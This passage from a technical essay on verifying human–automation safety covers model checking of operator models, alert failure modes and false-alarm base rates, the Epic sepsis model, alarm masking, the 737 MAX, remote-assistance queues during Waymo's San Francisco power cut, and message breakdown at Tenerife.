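The search also found sequences that the ten published runs had missed. In some of the new traces, the simulated controller finished with the Airbus before the traffic advisory (TA), as in 2002. Sometimes he then resolved the conflict, and sometimes the aircraft still collided. Rungta and colleagues conclude that the Airbus made the controller's problem worse in some cases but was not the only cause of the accident. The new traces support this, since finishing with the Airbus in time did not always prevent a collision.

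The search samples only three durations per activity, so it falls short of the "complete exploration" of the scenario's behaviour that Rungta and colleagues describe. The difference between an activity's shortest and longest times ranges from 2 seconds to a few hundred. If an activity can take between 20 and 220 seconds, the search tries only 20, 120 and perhaps 220 seconds. The ten simulation runs suggest that the dangerous period for the controller's order lasts only about six seconds, so a search with gaps of 100 seconds could miss it. Variations in other activities fill some of these gaps, but not necessarily all of them. Any collision the search finds can occur in the model, but finding none would not prove that the model was safe.

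The choice of scenario also limits what the search could reveal. Rungta and colleagues configured the model to recreate the accident, so they expected collisions. A designer would learn more from searching the configuration with two controllers, because its published runs ended safely and even one collision would be unexpected and worth investigating.

### Why a third of the traces is not a one-in-three chance

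A search gives every combination the same weight, however rare it is. Suppose the aircraft collided if and only if one activity took its maximum time. A third of the traces would then end in a collision, even if real controllers took that long only one time in fifty. Brahms can attach a percentage to a change in someone's beliefs, but in the Überlingen model every such change is certain, so the traces have no probabilities.

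The toy model shows how large the difference can be. Before the new rule, it has 20 traces, if each one ends with the correction or at 30 seconds. Eleven of them, or 55%, miss the deadline, and all eleven start with a failed alert. Now suppose, with invented figures, that the alert fails in one conflict in a thousand. When a conflict begins, the controller is free half the time, and otherwise he is equally likely to have 10 or 20 seconds of a job left. After each job he starts another half the time, and short and long jobs are equally common. With 10 seconds left and no alert, he misses the deadline 37.5% of the time, and with 20 seconds left, 50%. The overall probability is

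$$P = 0.001 \times \left(\tfrac14 \times 0.375 + \tfrac14 \times 0.5\right) \approx 0.00022$$

That is about one conflict in 4,600, although more than half of the traces fail. On a night when technicians have switched the alert off, the factor of 0.001 no longer applies and the probability rises to 22%.

### How the cost grows

The number of traces multiplies with each activity whose duration can vary. At 15 minutes per trace, the search times would be:

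| Activities that vary | Durations tried for each | Traces | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 2,187 | 23 days |
| 8 | 3 | 6,561 | 68 days |
| 10 | 3 | 59,049 | 1.7 years |
| 7 | 20 | 1.28 billion | 36,500 years |

Specialists call this growth "state explosion". The traces are independent, so ten machines could finish the first search in a little over two days, but they would make no practical difference to the last one.

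Rungta and colleagues estimated that generating all possible traces would take "a few weeks", which seems too low. Three weeks is enough for about 2,000 traces, and two activities with 45 possible durations each would already produce that many. The estimate fits the reduced search much better.

A checker can save a lot of work by storing the states it has visited. In the toy model, a controller who finishes one job at 10 seconds and starts another 10-second job is then in the same state as one who began with 20 seconds of a job left, with 10 seconds of work left in both cases. A checker that stores states explores what follows only once. The modified Brahms simulator doesn't store them, so it needs less memory but explores what follows twice.

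### When the operator's picture is wrong

Automation often behaves differently in different modes. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator thinks the system is in one mode but it is in another. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes both the real system and the operator's mental model of it as sets of states and transitions. A model checker then searches for a sequence of events after which the two no longer match.

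The optical short-term conflict alert (STCA) at Zurich suits this approach because a search would need only two events to find a mismatch between the controller's mental model and the real system. The technicians switch to fallback mode, and then a conflict begins. The mental model now predicts an optical alert, but the real screen does not change.

According to Bolton's review, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann compared real systems with mental models in this way for an aircraft autopilot and a car's cruise control. They also reversed the method to design displays, using an algorithm that merges states the operator doesn't need to tell apart, as long as merging them creates no confusion. The display must distinguish the states that remain.

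Writing down the mental model is the hard part, because different operators may hold different ones. The mode problems that Rushby and colleagues found in the MD-88 airliner's autopilot were already known, so this result does not show how well the method finds new ones. A list of standard questions can help an analyst who has no accident to work from. Javaux, Wortelen and colleagues (2014) offer 38, drawn from research on automation, in *A Methodology for Analyzing Human-Automation Interactions in Flight Operations Using Formal Verification*. One is whether the operator is informed when the automation changes state, and for the optical STCA at Zurich the answer would have been no.

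### Checking people who follow the procedure

A mental model describes what operators believe, but a checker also needs a description of what they do. Analysts often use a task model for this. It breaks a goal into activities and then into single actions, such as pressing a key, with conditions for when each may start, repeat and end. Bolton and Bass (2010), in *Formally verifying human–automation interaction as part of a system model*, combine a task model with separate models of the person's goal, the device's controls and displays, its automation, and the surroundings. Adding a task model can even make the search smaller, because it rules out many actions the device would accept.

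Bolton applied this method to a driver approaching traffic lights, to check that the car can never reach the junction while moving if the light is red. The search found a seven-step counterexample in which the driver makes no mistake according to the task model. The driver reaches his desired speed, switches on the cruise control and takes his foot off the pedal. Another car wants to merge, so he speeds up to let it in behind him. The light turns yellow, and he releases the pedal to roll to a stop. The car slows down, so he assumes the cruise control is off. But it slows only to the cruising speed, and he drives through the red light.

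Bolton then added an indicator light for the cruise control and changed the task model so that the driver checks the light before rolling to a stop. With these changes, the property held. The proof therefore assumes that the driver looks at the light, just as the repaired toy model assumes that the controller looks at his screen between jobs.

### Adding mistakes automatically

People also make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key. An analyst who added likely mistakes by hand would miss the ones that nobody thought of. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, generate mistakes automatically. Their program replaces each action in a task model with a structure that also lets the person omit the action, repeat it or do something else. The analyst sets the maximum number of mistakes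 in one trace.

They tested the method on a simplified radiation therapy machine, based loosely on the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The machine has an electron mode and an X-ray mode. The X-ray mode uses about 100 times as much beam current and needs a spreader in front of the beam. The property was that the beam must never fire at X-ray power with the spreader out of place:

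$$G\,\neg\,(\text{fired} \wedge \text{X-ray power} \wedge \text{spreader out})$$

When the operator made no mistakes, the property held in all 1,648 states, and the check took less than a second. When the program allowed one mistake, it found a counterexample in 44 seconds:

1. The operator wants the electron mode but presses "X" instead of "E". The machine sets X-ray power and moves the spreader into place.
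2. The operator sees the wrong treatment data and presses the "up" key to go back.
3. The operator presses "E". The spreader moves out, but the power takes longer to change.
4. The operator confirms the data, the machine shows that the beam is ready, and the operator fires it at X-ray power without the spreader.

The operator had made one slip, noticed it and corrected it. Training people to correct their mistakes faster would not help, because the danger comes from firing before the power has changed. Bolton and colleagues changed the design so that the beam becomes ready only at the correct power. The property then held with up to four mistakes. The search with one mistake covered 114,708 states and took 47 seconds.

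Allowing one mistake made the search about 70 times larger, although the design had also changed slightly. In separate benchmarks, the number of states grew roughly exponentially with the number of mistakes allowed. The largest benchmark, with eight mistakes and 16 possible actions, needed more than the computer's 16 gigabytes of memory. Bolton and colleagues recommend starting with one mistake and raising the limit gradually. The counterexample above suggests that allowing a single mistake can reveal a serious fault, though this fault closely resembled a known one in the Therac-25.

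### What a proof leaves out

The main objection to model checking people is that a proof covers only the behaviour in the model. The proof that the repaired toy model meets its deadline is correct, but it depends on no job lasting more than 20 seconds. Telephone and radio calls on the night of the Überlingen accident took 20 to 30 seconds. If a conflict begins when the controller has 30 seconds of a call left and the alert has failed, the correction comes after 40 seconds, and the proof doesn't cover that case.

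Automatically generated mistakes have the same limitation. The method that Bolton and colleagues used on the radiation machine cannot represent an action that comes too early or too late, so it could not have found the collision at Überlingen, where the timing of an order mattered. The checker also abandons a trace when the simulated person reaches a situation the task model does not cover, whereas a real person would try something. Bolton, Molinaro and Houser note in *A Formal Method for Assessing the Impact of Task-based Erroneous Human Behavior* that two earlier methods, one that altered the visible sequence of actions and one that simulated lapses of attention, could not reproduce each other's failures. A proof that a design tolerates "up to four mistakes" therefore depends on which kinds of mistake the program can generate. Their newer method covers both kinds, and they report that it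 also found previously unknown failures in the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter.

An analyst can avoid guessing what people do by letting the simulated operator take any action at any time. A property that holds under those conditions holds whatever the operator does. But many properties will fail, since a pilot can always crash an aircraft, and many counterexamples will describe things no operator would do. Javaux and colleagues point out that even with more realistic models, someone has to pick out the relevant counterexamples by hand. The approach works best for devices that can block a dangerous action, such as the one whose beam is not ready until the power is right.

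Refinement is a slower but more widely applicable remedy. Rungta and colleagues propose starting with generic controllers and pilots based on published research and adding detail as a design approaches use at a particular site. The analyst then checks whether each counterexample could happen in the real work. If it could, the design needs changing; otherwise, the model does. This mostly corrects models that are too pessimistic. A proof that depends on a controller never making long calls produces no counterexample to check, so the analyst also has to compare the assumptions behind each proof with observations of real work. Wang and Pinto (2023) write in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that people are considerably harder to model than machines or their surroundings, and that states such as workload, trust and boredom are difficult to define precisely or measure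 directly.

An ordinary search also treats rare and common traces alike, a weakness that probabilistic model checking addresses. Rungta and colleagues suggest passing their traces to PRISM, a program that calculates how likely a property is to hold, as was done by hand for the toy model. They also suggest replacing fixed settings with probabilities, such as the chance that the telephones are down, that STCA is in maintenance or that the second controller is on a break. Those probabilities would have to allow for common causes, such as the maintenance at Zurich that affected both the telephones and STCA.

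Model checking and simulation can also make up for each other's weaknesses. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two to find, early in design, cases where automation would surprise pilots. One way to combine them is to use model checking to search a small, simplified model for dangerous sequences, then replay each one in a detailed simulation to see whether the timing is plausible. For the toy counterexample, the simulation would show whether a controller can go from a telephone call to another crew without glancing at the radar.

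Machine learning also makes the machine harder to model. Engineers can usually take a conventional device's transitions from its design, but a learned component has no comparable list of rules. An analyst can assume that, like the busy controller, the component may miss a conflict or report one that does not exist, and check whether the rest of the work system can handle these errors. The proof then covers any behaviour within those limits, but only tests of the component can show whether it stays within them.

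## Checking that alerts work for the people who receive them

In the toy model of a busy controller, a working alert makes him stop what he is doing and correct the conflict within ten seconds. A real controller may not hear the alert, or he may have heard so many false ones that he finishes his telephone call first.

An alert can fail in at least seven ways, and each needs its own test:

| Failure | Test that reveals it |
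|---|---|
| Not issued | Replay dangerous situations, including slow and unusual ones, and count those with no alert |
| Inhibited or switched off without notice | Disable the alert in every way the work allows, then ask the user whether it is on |
| Too late | Time the alert against the moment when a person must act, allowing for the person's reaction |
| False | Run the alert silently during ordinary work and count how many alerts are true |
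| Masked by another sound | Search the combinations and start times of all sounds in the room |
| Lost among many | Simulate the underlying fault, so that every alert it causes appears together |
| Not understood | Give the alert to users without warning and record what they do first |

A team can run the first five tests largely on recorded data or in a workshop. The last two need people who use the alert in their work, and those people should be doing the rest of their job at the same time.

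### Alerts that never come or come too late

ASDE-X, a system at 35 major US airports, tracks aircraft on the ground and alerts tower controllers to runway conflicts. In 2023 it sounded an alert at Kennedy Airport in New York as a Boeing 737 accelerated towards a Boeing 777 that was crossing the same runway. The controller cancelled the 737's takeoff five seconds after the alert, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. In another incident, the NTSB found that a controller took four seconds to do the same.

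In April 2024, a controller at Kennedy airport cleared a Swiss airliner for takeoff, and another controller then cleared four jets to cross the same runway. ASDE-X, which warns controllers of possible runway collisions, issued no alert because, according to the NTSB, the Swiss aircraft never reached the acceleration and speed that trigger one. Its crew saw the traffic and stopped. ASDE-X had worked as designed, so it would have passed a test that used only normal takeoffs. Testers also need cases just below each threshold, and for each case they should ask who would notice the danger without the alert.

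It is easy to test whether an alert can be off without the user knowing. The tester disables the alert through maintenance, a lost data feed, a volume control and any user setting, each time asking the person at the desk whether it is working. At Zurich in 2002, the controller would have said that his optical short-term conflict alert (STCA) was working when it was off.

A limit on how late an alert can come has to allow for the time a person takes to react. At 121 miles per hour, the 737's top speed at Kennedy, an aircraft covers almost 900 feet in the five seconds the controller took to react. The alert therefore has to come while the aircraft still has about 900 feet more runway than it needs to brake.

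### Why most alerts can be false

Lowering the thresholds would catch more slow takeoffs, but it would also produce more false alerts. When the danger is rare, most alerts are false even if the system is accurate.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 patients have a dangerous condition. An alert detects 90% of them (its *sensitivity*) and also sounds for 5% of the healthy patients (its *false-positive rate*). It then sounds for 90 of the 100 sick patients and 495 of the 9,900 healthy ones. The share of alerts that are true, called the *positive predictive value* (PPV), is

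$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{585} \approx 15\%$$

Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

| Change | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 17% |
| False-positive rate falls to 1% | 48% |
| 10% of patients have the condition | 67% |

As the last row shows, the same software may do well in intensive care but disappoint on an ordinary ward, because a smaller share of the patients there are ill.

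### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, published what they described as the model's first independent validation. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis.

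The model scored 0.63 on the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, and Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations with scores ranging from 0.47 to 0.83.

Some of the alerts also came too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median lead time of 0 minutes in two county emergency departments, so at least half of the alerts gave no advance warning.

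Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They also ran the old version silently on the same patients. The new version performed better in all four systems, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. When thresholds were set to detect 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were true, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's.

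Michigan took part in both the 2021 and the 2026 studies, and its results show the base rate at work:

| Michigan | Version 1 (2018–2019) | Version 2 (2024–2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 7% | 4.1% |
| Sensitivity | 33% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 17% | 17% |
| Share of alerts that are true | 12% | 13% |

The new version detected nearly twice the share of sepsis cases at the same false-positive rate, but a nurse would hardly have noticed a difference in how often alerts were right. If 7% of visits had still involved sepsis, about 21% of alerts would have been right. This comparison is rough because the two studies selected patients differently. The second excluded patients who already had sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of Michigan's cases.

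The results also depend on how researchers count alerts. The figures above count each hospital visit once, but the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted every score above the threshold, and treated it as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, 2% to 4% were correct. Staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one such case. A hospital can silence repeated alerts for the same patient, but it then has to check that doing so does not hide a patient who is getting worse.

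Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently before their hospitals decided whether to use it. At one threshold it detected 82% of cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct. An order for a lactate test often means that doctors already suspect sepsis, so the researchers also tested the model without the scores that came after such an order. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which suggests that some of the model's apparent skill came from the doctors' own suspicions. Removing scores that came after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no such difference.

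Other results show why a buyer should not rely on the AUROC alone. A review of 22 validations of Epic's tools, described by TechTarget, found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, report AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 for a different model and call its performance strong. But averaged across all thresholds, only about 18% to 25% of that model's alerts were true.

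An alert with low precision can still be useful. If checking a patient takes two minutes and early treatment saves lives, seven false alerts for each true one may be acceptable. The best way to find out is a trial that measures deaths. Arabi and colleagues published one in 2025, covering about 60,000 patients in Saudi hospital wards, and found that a simple electronic sepsis alert reduced deaths within 90 days by about 15%. The trial shows that such alerts can help, but it tested a different alert from Epic's, so the result does not apply to Epic's model.

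### How false alerts change what people do

In a 1995 laboratory study, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave people a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. If staff did this with the alert in the worked example, and could not tell true alerts from false ones, they would respond to 15% of all alerts. The alert sounds for 90 of the 100 sick patients, but staff would respond for only about 14 of those 90.

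Experienced operators may handle false alerts better than the laboratory participants did. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined recorded conflict alerts at five US control centres. Nearly half were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts did not respond less often or more slowly. Controllers can check an alert against the radar and have often noticed the conflict before the alert sounds, while the laboratory participants had much less information.

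A verifier cannot use the share of true alerts to predict how people will respond, so the verifier has to measure the response as well. The verifier should measure it again after several months, because new users do not yet know how often the alert is wrong.

### A false warning at Boston

People can also respond sensibly to a false alert and still end up in danger. On 20 June 2026, a Delta Airbus A319 and an American Airlines Boeing 737 came within about 670 feet of each other at Boston's Logan Airport. The NTSB's preliminary account, which NTSB Reports (2026), an independent archive, reproduces, gives these times:

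| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:32:35 | The controller clears the Delta flight to land on runway 33L |
| 11:33:43 | He clears the American flight to take off on runway 27, which crosses it |
| 11:34:06 | The American aircraft starts to move, then stops 8 seconds later |
| 11:34:37 | It starts its takeoff again |
| 11:34:45 | The Delta crew begins to report that it is abandoning the landing |
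| 11:34:50 | The controller asks the American crew where they are going |

The American crew had received a warning that the aircraft was not set up correctly for takeoff. They reduced power, checked the flaps and other settings, decided that the warning was probably wrong, and started again. This took 31 seconds. The controller had planned for the American aircraft to be gone before the Delta flight arrived. He thought he saw the American aircraft start rolling, then turned to a small aircraft that still had to leave the Delta flight's runway.

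CNN's headline "Two planes nearly collided in Boston after a false alarm" links the near-collision to the warning, but the NTSB has not yet determined the cause or established that the warning was false. The cockpit voice recordings had already been overwritten when investigators asked for them, so they have to rely on the crew's memory of how they concluded that the warning was false.

The alerts meant to catch such a conflict did little to help. A second controller and a supervisor both recalled that ASDE-X sounded only after the Delta crew had begun to act. The first controller heard it, looked out and was confused, because the small aircraft was just leaving the runway. The alert was correct, but he matched it to the wrong conflict. He normally tilted an aircraft's paper strip after clearing the aircraft for takeoff, and this strip was straight, so he also came to believe he had never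 cleared the aircraft.

Red lights on runway 27 are meant to warn pilots when it is unsafe to take off. According to the preliminary analysis, they came on again while the Delta flight was on its final approach, but neither pilot of the American flight saw any lit. Investigators will need to know the exact second the lights came on to tell whether they were too late or the pilots missed them.

The check that worked was the Delta captain's decision to watch the American aircraft after seeing it stop. Testing the takeoff warning only in the American cockpit would have revealed nothing wrong, since the crew stopped and checked as they should. Testers also need to give a false warning at the worst moment for everyone else, such as when another aircraft is a mile from landing, and see whether the tower controllers notice the delay.

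### Sounds that hide other sounds

A loud tone can make a quieter one inaudible, especially if the two are close in pitch. This is called *masking*. Two medical alarms can each be audible alone, but one may mask the other when both sound together.

Listening tests alone are unlikely to find every case in which alarms mask one another. A room with 20 different alarms has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the result can also depend on when each alarm starts. Suppose a monitor gives a 0.2-second beep every 2 seconds, and a pump gives a louder 0.5-second tone of nearly the same pitch, also every 2 seconds. If the beep starts in the first 0.3 seconds of the tone, the tone covers it and, because both repeat at the same interval, every later beep too. This happens for 15% of start times, so a tester who starts the pair at random five times has a 44% chance of missing it.

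*A Formal Approach to Discovering Simultaneous Additive Masking between Auditory Medical Alarms* (Hasanain, Boyd and colleagues, 2017) automates the search for alarms that other alarms can hide. Masking is "additive" when several sounds together may hide an alarm that none of them could hide alone. The paper represents each alarm as a sequence of tones and pauses, with the pitch, loudness and length of each tone. Formulas from research on hearing give the level a tone must exceed to be audible beside others. A model checker then tries the possible start times and looks for a case in which one alarm sounds from beginning to end without ever being audible.

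The counterexample often suggests a fix. If the monitor in the example beeped every 2.1 seconds instead, each beep would start 0.1 seconds later relative to the pump's tone. The tone could then hide at most four beeps in a row, and staff could hear the fifth. Changing the pitch would also work.

Such a model does not account for conversation, closed doors or a nurse's hearing loss, so someone still has to listen for the alerts in the real room at a busy time.

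### Many alerts from one fault

A Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed shortly after takeoff in Indonesia in October 2018, and another did in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights one sensor gave a false high reading.

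NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing assessed the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing assumed, as FAA guidance allowed, that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, correct it immediately with the controls, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. It therefore classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and this classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

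Boeing also tested pilots in a simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how the pilots responded, but they did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced one problem with fairly clear signs. The pilots in the accidents also had a control column that shook to warn of a stall and alerts that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The Ethiopian crew also had a general caution alert.

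The way MCAS behaved also made the problem harder for pilots to recognise. Boeing expected them to identify a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. On the Indonesian flight, MCAS moved the stabiliser for 10 seconds, the crew corrected it, and about 5 seconds later MCAS started again. This happened more than 20 times in the last six minutes.

The same Indonesian aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew landed safely. The captain switched off the electric stabiliser controls only after the stabiliser had moved several times, turned them on again, and then switched them off for good when the problem returned. His crew worked through three checklists, only one of which dealt with the stabiliser. Three crews faced the fault and each responded differently. The NTSB found that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions, including that of the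 crew that landed safely.

Verifiers should simulate the cause of a failure instead of its symptom. A better test would simulate a sensor failure just after takeoff, with crews who do not expect it, and let every resulting alert appear. Testers would record which checklist each crew starts first and how long the crew takes to switch off the stabiliser controls.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a fault can cause whenever they assume pilots will respond promptly. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, and standards for displays that show pilots what to do first. In November 2020 the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again, with software that compares both sensors and acts only once for each high reading. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which barred the FAA, after two years, from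 certifying new airliners unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritise. In 2022 Congress exempted designs already in progress, including two 737 MAX models, but required further safety improvements to the MAX.

### What the standards require

The 737 MAX was already subject to a rule on alerts. The US regulation 14 CFR 25.1322 requires alerts that crews can easily detect and understand under all foreseeable conditions, including when there are several alerts at once. A tester cannot measure "easily" without first choosing a time limit and an acceptable error rate. Other standards give more numbers:

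| Standard | Field | Demands a tester can measure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 25.1322 | Airliners | Warnings and cautions reach at least two senses; warnings are red, cautions amber or yellow |
| ISA-18.2 | Process plants | About one alarm per operator every 10 minutes, two at most; never more than 10 in 10 minutes |
| EEMUA 191 | Process plants | Less than one alarm every 10 minutes in normal operation; fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes after a major upset |
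| IEC 60601-1-8 | Medical equipment | High priority flashes red 1.4 to 2.8 times a second, medium yellow 0.4 to 0.8 times; visible from 4 metres |

The figures in ISA-18.2 and EEMUA 191 are targets based more on industrial experience than on experiments. They are still useful because an average can hide a flood of alarms. A plant with 144 alarms in a day averages one every 10 minutes, but if 100 of them come in the same 10 minutes, the operator has 6 seconds for each.

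Showing that one device meets a standard does not show that people will hear its alarm when other alarms sound in the same room. Bolton and colleagues found that the alarm sounds specified in IEC 60601-1-8, the standard for medical alarms, could mask one another.

### More requests than people can answer

Even when every alert is true, audible and clear, people need time to deal with it. Suppose eight operators help a fleet of driverless cars and each request takes half a minute. Together they can clear 16 requests a minute. If 40 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 24 every minute. After 10 minutes, 240 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait 15 minutes. If arrivals then fall to 10 a minute, the operators need another 40 minutes to catch up.

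Delays begin well before the operators reach their limit, because requests come in bunches and some take longer than others. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and variable handling times, gives these average waits for the same eight operators:

| Requests per minute | Share of capacity | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 75% | 5 seconds |
| 15 | 94% | 48 seconds |
| 16 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

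Increasing the requests from 12 to 15 a minute makes the wait nine times as long. A manager who sees the operators coping at 12 might easily conclude that they could manage 15.

Cars run by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog, which delayed responses and added to the congestion.

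Waymo's later filing to the state regulator (2026) gives more detail. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for five hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended the service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

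*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), gives a less favourable account. It says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. It counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which fits Waymo's figures, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593.

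Testing the equipment would not have revealed the problem. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical delay between a car and an operator as 150 to 250 milliseconds, so the minutes of waiting must have come from the queue. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

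Outsiders cannot calculate how close Waymo normally is to its limit. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. But none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The ratio means little without that figure. Even an average would not be enough, because cars' requests for help are mostly unrelated on a normal day, whereas a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at the same time.

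Waymo now marks areas without power so that its cars request help less often, and it has an internal alert for sudden surges in requests. Reducing requests is probably the better remedy. In the example with eight operators, halving the handling time would raise capacity to 32 requests a minute, but the backlog would still grow by 8 a minute. Cutting the 40 requests a minute by two thirds would leave about 13, which the operators could handle. The cars would then make some decisions they used to refer to operators, so the company also has to verify that those decisions are safe.

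A load test should start with an event that affects many cars at once and include every queue that the event fills. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services during the power cut, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

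## Checking that warnings are communicated

A warning often depends on the person who receives an alert telling somebody else, so a verifier has to test that step too. A dispatcher who spends 53 minutes on hold has noticed a problem and knows whom to tell, but has not delivered the message. The Karlsruhe controllers who telephoned Zurich in 2002 also failed to get their warning through.

### Eight stages of a message

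A spoken warning can fail at any of eight stages:

| Stage | Typical failure | Who can tell at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Nobody sees the danger | Nobody |
| Judged worth saying | Somebody sees it and stays silent | Only that person |
| Sent | The speaker uses the wrong frequency | The speaker, if no reply comes |
| Carried | The line is dead or two calls overlap | The speaker, if no reply comes |
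| Heard | The receiver is listening to somebody else | The speaker, if no reply comes |
| Understood | The words have two meanings | Often nobody, because both sides think they agree |
| Confirmed | The receiver repeats the message wrongly | The speaker, or anyone else listening |
| Acted on | The receiver understands and carries on as before | The speaker, if the result is visible |

Most accidents involve several messages, so the analyst examines a breakdown one message at a time. For each message, the analyst writes down what the sender wanted the receiver to know, and by when, then goes down the table to the first stage that failed. Later stages usually fail as a consequence, since nobody can confirm a call that never arrived. The analyst then finds out whether anyone could tell at the time that the message had failed, and what other route existed.

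When a warning doesn't get through, whether anyone can tell often matters more than which stage failed. A sender who knows the message was lost can repeat it, try another route or refuse to go on. If both sides believe it arrived, nobody will try another route, however good that route is.

### The Tenerife collision

On 27 March 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Los Rodeos airport in Tenerife, killing 583 people. It remains the deadliest accident in aviation. The tower could not see either aircraft through the thick fog, and the airport had no ground radar. A KLM 747 stood at one end of the runway, ready for takeoff, while a Pan Am 747 was still taxiing towards it on the same runway.

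According to the Spanish investigators' report (1978), the KLM copilot told the tower that they were ready for take-off and waiting for their clearance. The controller's reply gave the route to fly after departure and contained the words "after take-off", but it did not give permission to take off. The copilot read the route back correctly and added that they were "now at take-off". As he was speaking, the captain released the brakes.

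The controller took the added words to mean that the KLM aircraft was waiting in the take-off position. He said "OK" and, after a short pause, told the KLM crew to stand by. In that pause the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions overlapped and produced a squeal of nearly four seconds in the KLM cockpit.

A few seconds later, the controller asked the Pan Am crew to report when they were clear, and they said they would. The KLM flight engineer heard this and asked his captain whether the Pan Am aircraft was not clear yet. The captain answered with an emphatic yes, meaning it was clear. The two aircraft collided about 15 seconds later.

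| Message | First stage that failed | Could anyone tell? | Other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLM crew: "now at take-off" | Understood | No, both sides thought they agreed | The controller could have asked what they meant |
| Controller: stand by | Carried | The KLM crew heard a squeal | They could have asked him to repeat it |
| Pan Am crew: still on the runway | Carried | The KLM crew heard a squeal | The next exchange, which the flight engineer heard |
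| Flight engineer: is he not clear? | Acted on | Yes, the flight engineer knew his doubt remained | Asking the tower |

Neither the controller nor the Pan Am crew could hear the overlap, because this kind of radio cannot receive while transmitting. The KLM aircraft was already rolling, so the overlap did not start the take-off, but it removed the best chance to stop it.

The Spanish investigators blamed the accident mainly on the captain's decision to take off without clearance. The Dutch authorities, in their comments on the report, put more weight on the misunderstanding between the crew and the tower. The table partly supports both views. The wording explains why the controller was not alarmed, but by the time the flight engineer spoke, the captain had a clear reason to check.

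International phraseology now reserves the word "take-off" for giving or cancelling a take-off clearance, and controllers and pilots otherwise say "departure". This removes the ambiguity, but two people can still speak at once.

### Marine One's calls to the tower

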